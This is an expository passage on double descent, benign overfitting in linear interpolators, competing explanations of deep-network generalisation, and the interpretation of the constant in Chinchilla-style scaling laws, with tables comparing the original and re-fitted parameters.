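Near p = 100, the exact fit is unique or nearly unique, and its weights have to be very large to reproduce the noise. With more coordinates there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise across many coordinates. But it also misses part of the signal. At p = 1,000 it leaves 90 per cent of the signal's variance unexplained, so a second descent in error need not end below the first.

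Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, dispute the interpretation of the experiments that did not use neural networks. For decision trees, Belkin and colleagues had added leaves to one tree until it fitted the sample, then averaged more and more full-sized trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately and found no second descent in either case. They could move or remove the peak by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier.

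In linear regression, the smallest-norm fit with more than n features is the same as ordinary least squares on n combinations of those features. Adding features past this threshold therefore improves the combinations but leaves the number of fitted quantities at n. Plotting risk against the effective number of parameters used on new instances restored the U shape. This analysis does not cover neural networks. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) supports it with results from tree-based models on a genomic task, where double descent appeared only when both kinds of complexity grew together.

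For their neural network curve, Belkin and colleagues started each small network from the trained weights of the next smaller one, but started the large networks from random weights. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) reports that the second descent on MNIST begins exactly at this switch and may be an artefact of it. The same paper still finds a second descent in random forests under its own complexity measure, which seems to conflict with Curth and colleagues' conclusion.

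*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that risk most often fell steadily as networks grew, and that double descent appeared when label noise was added. In *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, Lafon and Thomas (2021) describe experiments on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent of the training labels made wrong, in which the peak appears both as the network gets wider and as training gets longer. These experiments motivated a measure called *effective model complexity*, the largest sample size at which a training procedure still reaches an average training error near 0. The peak is conjectured to occur where this number is close to n. Effective model complexity depends on the training procedure and on P as well as on H, so it is not a capacity of the class.

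Wilson (in a paper discussed below) traces double descent back to at least 1989. It may have attracted little notice partly because statisticians used to study in-sample error, which is the error in predicting fresh outcomes at the same instances as in the sample. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, recalls that many textbook intuitions come from this setting. Every interpolator then predicts the recorded outcome at each instance, so its expected squared error is twice the noise variance however many parameters it has, and no second descent can occur.

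### How noise can do little harm

A linear learner can fit noise with almost no increase in its generalisation error. Suppose each instance has one strong coordinate with variance 1 and a million weak ones with variance 0.00001 each. The label is the strong coordinate plus noise of variance 1, so the Bayes risk under the squared loss is 1. The learner receives 1,000 observations and returns the linear rule of smallest norm that fits them all exactly.

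On the sampled instances, the weak coordinates have a total variance of 10 and together act as a nearly unique tag for each observation. The learner uses the strong coordinate to fit what the observations have in common and the tags to fit the remaining noise. The weight on the strong coordinate is about 1 per cent too small (10/1,010). A new instance's tag matches none of the old ones, so the noise stored in the weak weights adds only about 1,000/1,000,000 to the risk. Sampling error in the strong weight adds about the same amount. The risk is therefore roughly 1.002, the empirical risk is 0, and the excess risk is 0.002.

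Bartlett and two co-authors, whose work Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, describe such rules as the sum of a simple part that predicts and a "spiky" part that fits the noise. Mathematicians have proved that overfitting can be benign in linear regression, but, as *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) notes, only under explicit conditions on the data distribution. The example shows why some condition is necessary. If the label depended equally on all the weak coordinates instead, the same learner, with the same H, sample size and way of breaking ties, would recover about a thousandth of the signal.

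### Three explanations

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already covers these cases. The key idea is a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some rules that does not exclude the others. One example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x, so the fit uses high powers only when they reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty. On three regression problems of varying complexity, this polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 at every sample size. A similar polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise perfectly and still fit structured data sensibly.

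Wilson's theoretical argument relies on the description-length bound, in which the penalty depends on the number of bits needed to write down the learned rule, not on the size of H. A trained network with millions of parameters may compress to a small file. Wilson cites a bound from 2022 that puts the error of one such network on CIFAR-10 at no more than 16.6 per cent, with probability at least 95 per cent. Unlike VC dimension, the description-length bound distinguishes networks fitted to true labels from those fitted to random ones, because the latter do not compress. Larger networks often compress better after training than smaller ones, which would account for the second descent.

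Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, defend the related view that the prior over a model's parameters can give a very large model low risk, even though Bayesian model comparison favours small models. In their example of 20 noisy points from a sine curve, the best polynomial in the classical range has degree 5. Test error peaks around degree 20 and is lower again at degree 50.

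The description-length bound works less well when a rule fits noisy labels perfectly. To interpolate a sample from G1, a rule must record which labels random error reversed. This very probably takes about 0.47n bits, the entropy of the errors, in any encoding fixed in advance. The penalty is then about 0.40 at every sample size, although the best interpolator has a risk of 0.10. If errors reversed 20 per cent of labels, the penalty would be 0.50, the same as the risk of random guessing. The bound is therefore most useful for rules that fit structured data closely without storing much noise. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) states that no earlier framework has directly explained double descent in full generality. Its compression bound separates possible causes but gives no tight risk formula for deep networks.

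Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the new accounts rely on the simplicity of individual rules, and they know of no theorem that links this simplicity to low risk. Bounds based on the norm of the weights apply to the class of all rules with a norm that small. Description-length bounds do apply to a single rule, but they are tight only if the rules that fit the data are short in the chosen encoding, which is an assumption about the learning problem. A small norm is also an unreliable sign of low risk. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, preprocessing the images cut the error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

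The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what needs explaining. If a network fits the data and compresses well, the bound holds without assuming that the world is simple, and it is a good reason to expect low risk from that network. The bound does not explain why the data admitted a short and accurate rule, and Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that this explanation must depend on some property of the data generator.

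A third view focuses on the generators, because a complex class with no PAC guarantee may still suit a restricted set of distributions. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss an argument by Batterman and Woodward that real photographs have a particular statistical structure, including power-law correlations, which deep networks are well suited to exploit. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found that ReLU networks are close to optimal for images but less suitable for tabular data. This view fits the linear example above, where the same learner succeeded under one generator and failed under another. It lacks generality, however, because each domain needs its own account.

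| Explanation | What it constrains |
|---|---|
| Training reaches only a simple set of rules | The hypothesis class |
| A soft preference among rules | No set directly; it ranks the rules in H, and the bound is small only for suitable generators |
| Real data come from a restricted set of distributions | The concept class |
| People collect and tidy data so that simple patterns appear | The sample space, and through it the concept class |

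The results with random labels are strong evidence against the explanation in the first row. The other explanations are compatible with one another, and the soft preference must be combined with one of the last two to explain why the rules it favours are accurate.

### Scaling laws as a decomposition of risk

Large language models usually do not interpolate their training text, and they typically train on most of it about once. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how their loss changes with scale. The loss falls smoothly, and researchers fit curves called *scaling laws* to it.

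A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The instance is the preceding text, the label is the next token, and the loss is the log loss, here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, modelled the loss of a network with N parameters trained on D tokens as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

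They based this form on a decomposition of risk into three terms. The first, E, is the Bayes risk, which they also call the "entropy of natural text". The second is the approximation error of networks with N parameters. The third combines the estimation error with the optimisation error that comes from going through the data only once.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the more than 400 training runs from a published plot and refitted the curve. The original researchers confirmed that their fitting procedure had stopped too early because it averaged the losses instead of summing them. The last three rows of the table show each fit applied to Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

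| | Original fit | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (standard error 0.03) |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Model-size term for Chinchilla | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term for Chinchilla | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The two fits predict similar losses but divide them differently between E, usually interpreted as the Bayes risk, and the excess over it. Chinchilla's excess is 0.23 nats under the original fit and 0.16 under the re-fit. E differs by 0.12 nats between the fits, which is more than the model-size term.

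Recent papers still interpret E as an entropy. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the formula to models that do not generate text strictly from left to right, and calls E the entropy of the true data-generating process. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) equates E with the entropy of natural text.

One reason to doubt that a fitted E equals the Bayes risk is that E is the loss at infinite N and D, far from any observation. For example, the curves 1.8 + 482/N^0.35 and 1.7 + 119/N^0.267 differ by at most about 0.03 between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, but their constants differ by 0.1.

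In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found the same difficulty in real data. They re-fitted four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training computation, the highest and lowest forecasts of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Better optimisation does not always remove the ambiguity. On synthetic data, two fits within 1 per cent of the optimum differed by a factor of 74.6.

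The formula itself is also an assumption, as *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) states explicitly before listing several alternatives. One of these, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, has no constant, so its loss tends to 0 as N and D grow. Taken literally as a description of risk, it would mean that the next token is fully predictable from the preceding text. If part of the true loss falls much more slowly than a power law, a fit over a limited range will include that part in E.

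Even if the formula were exact and the fit perfect, E would be the limit of the loss for only one family of networks and one training method. That limit equals the Bayes risk only if the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors all vanish as the networks and the data grow, and is higher otherwise.

The Bayes risk also depends on the sample space and the generator, so there is no single entropy of natural text for E to match. Splitting the same text into longer tokens changes the loss per token, and changing the collection of documents changes P. The Bayes risk is probably lower for a network that sees 100,000 preceding tokens than for one that sees the last 2,000, because names and facts from earlier in a document help predict later words.
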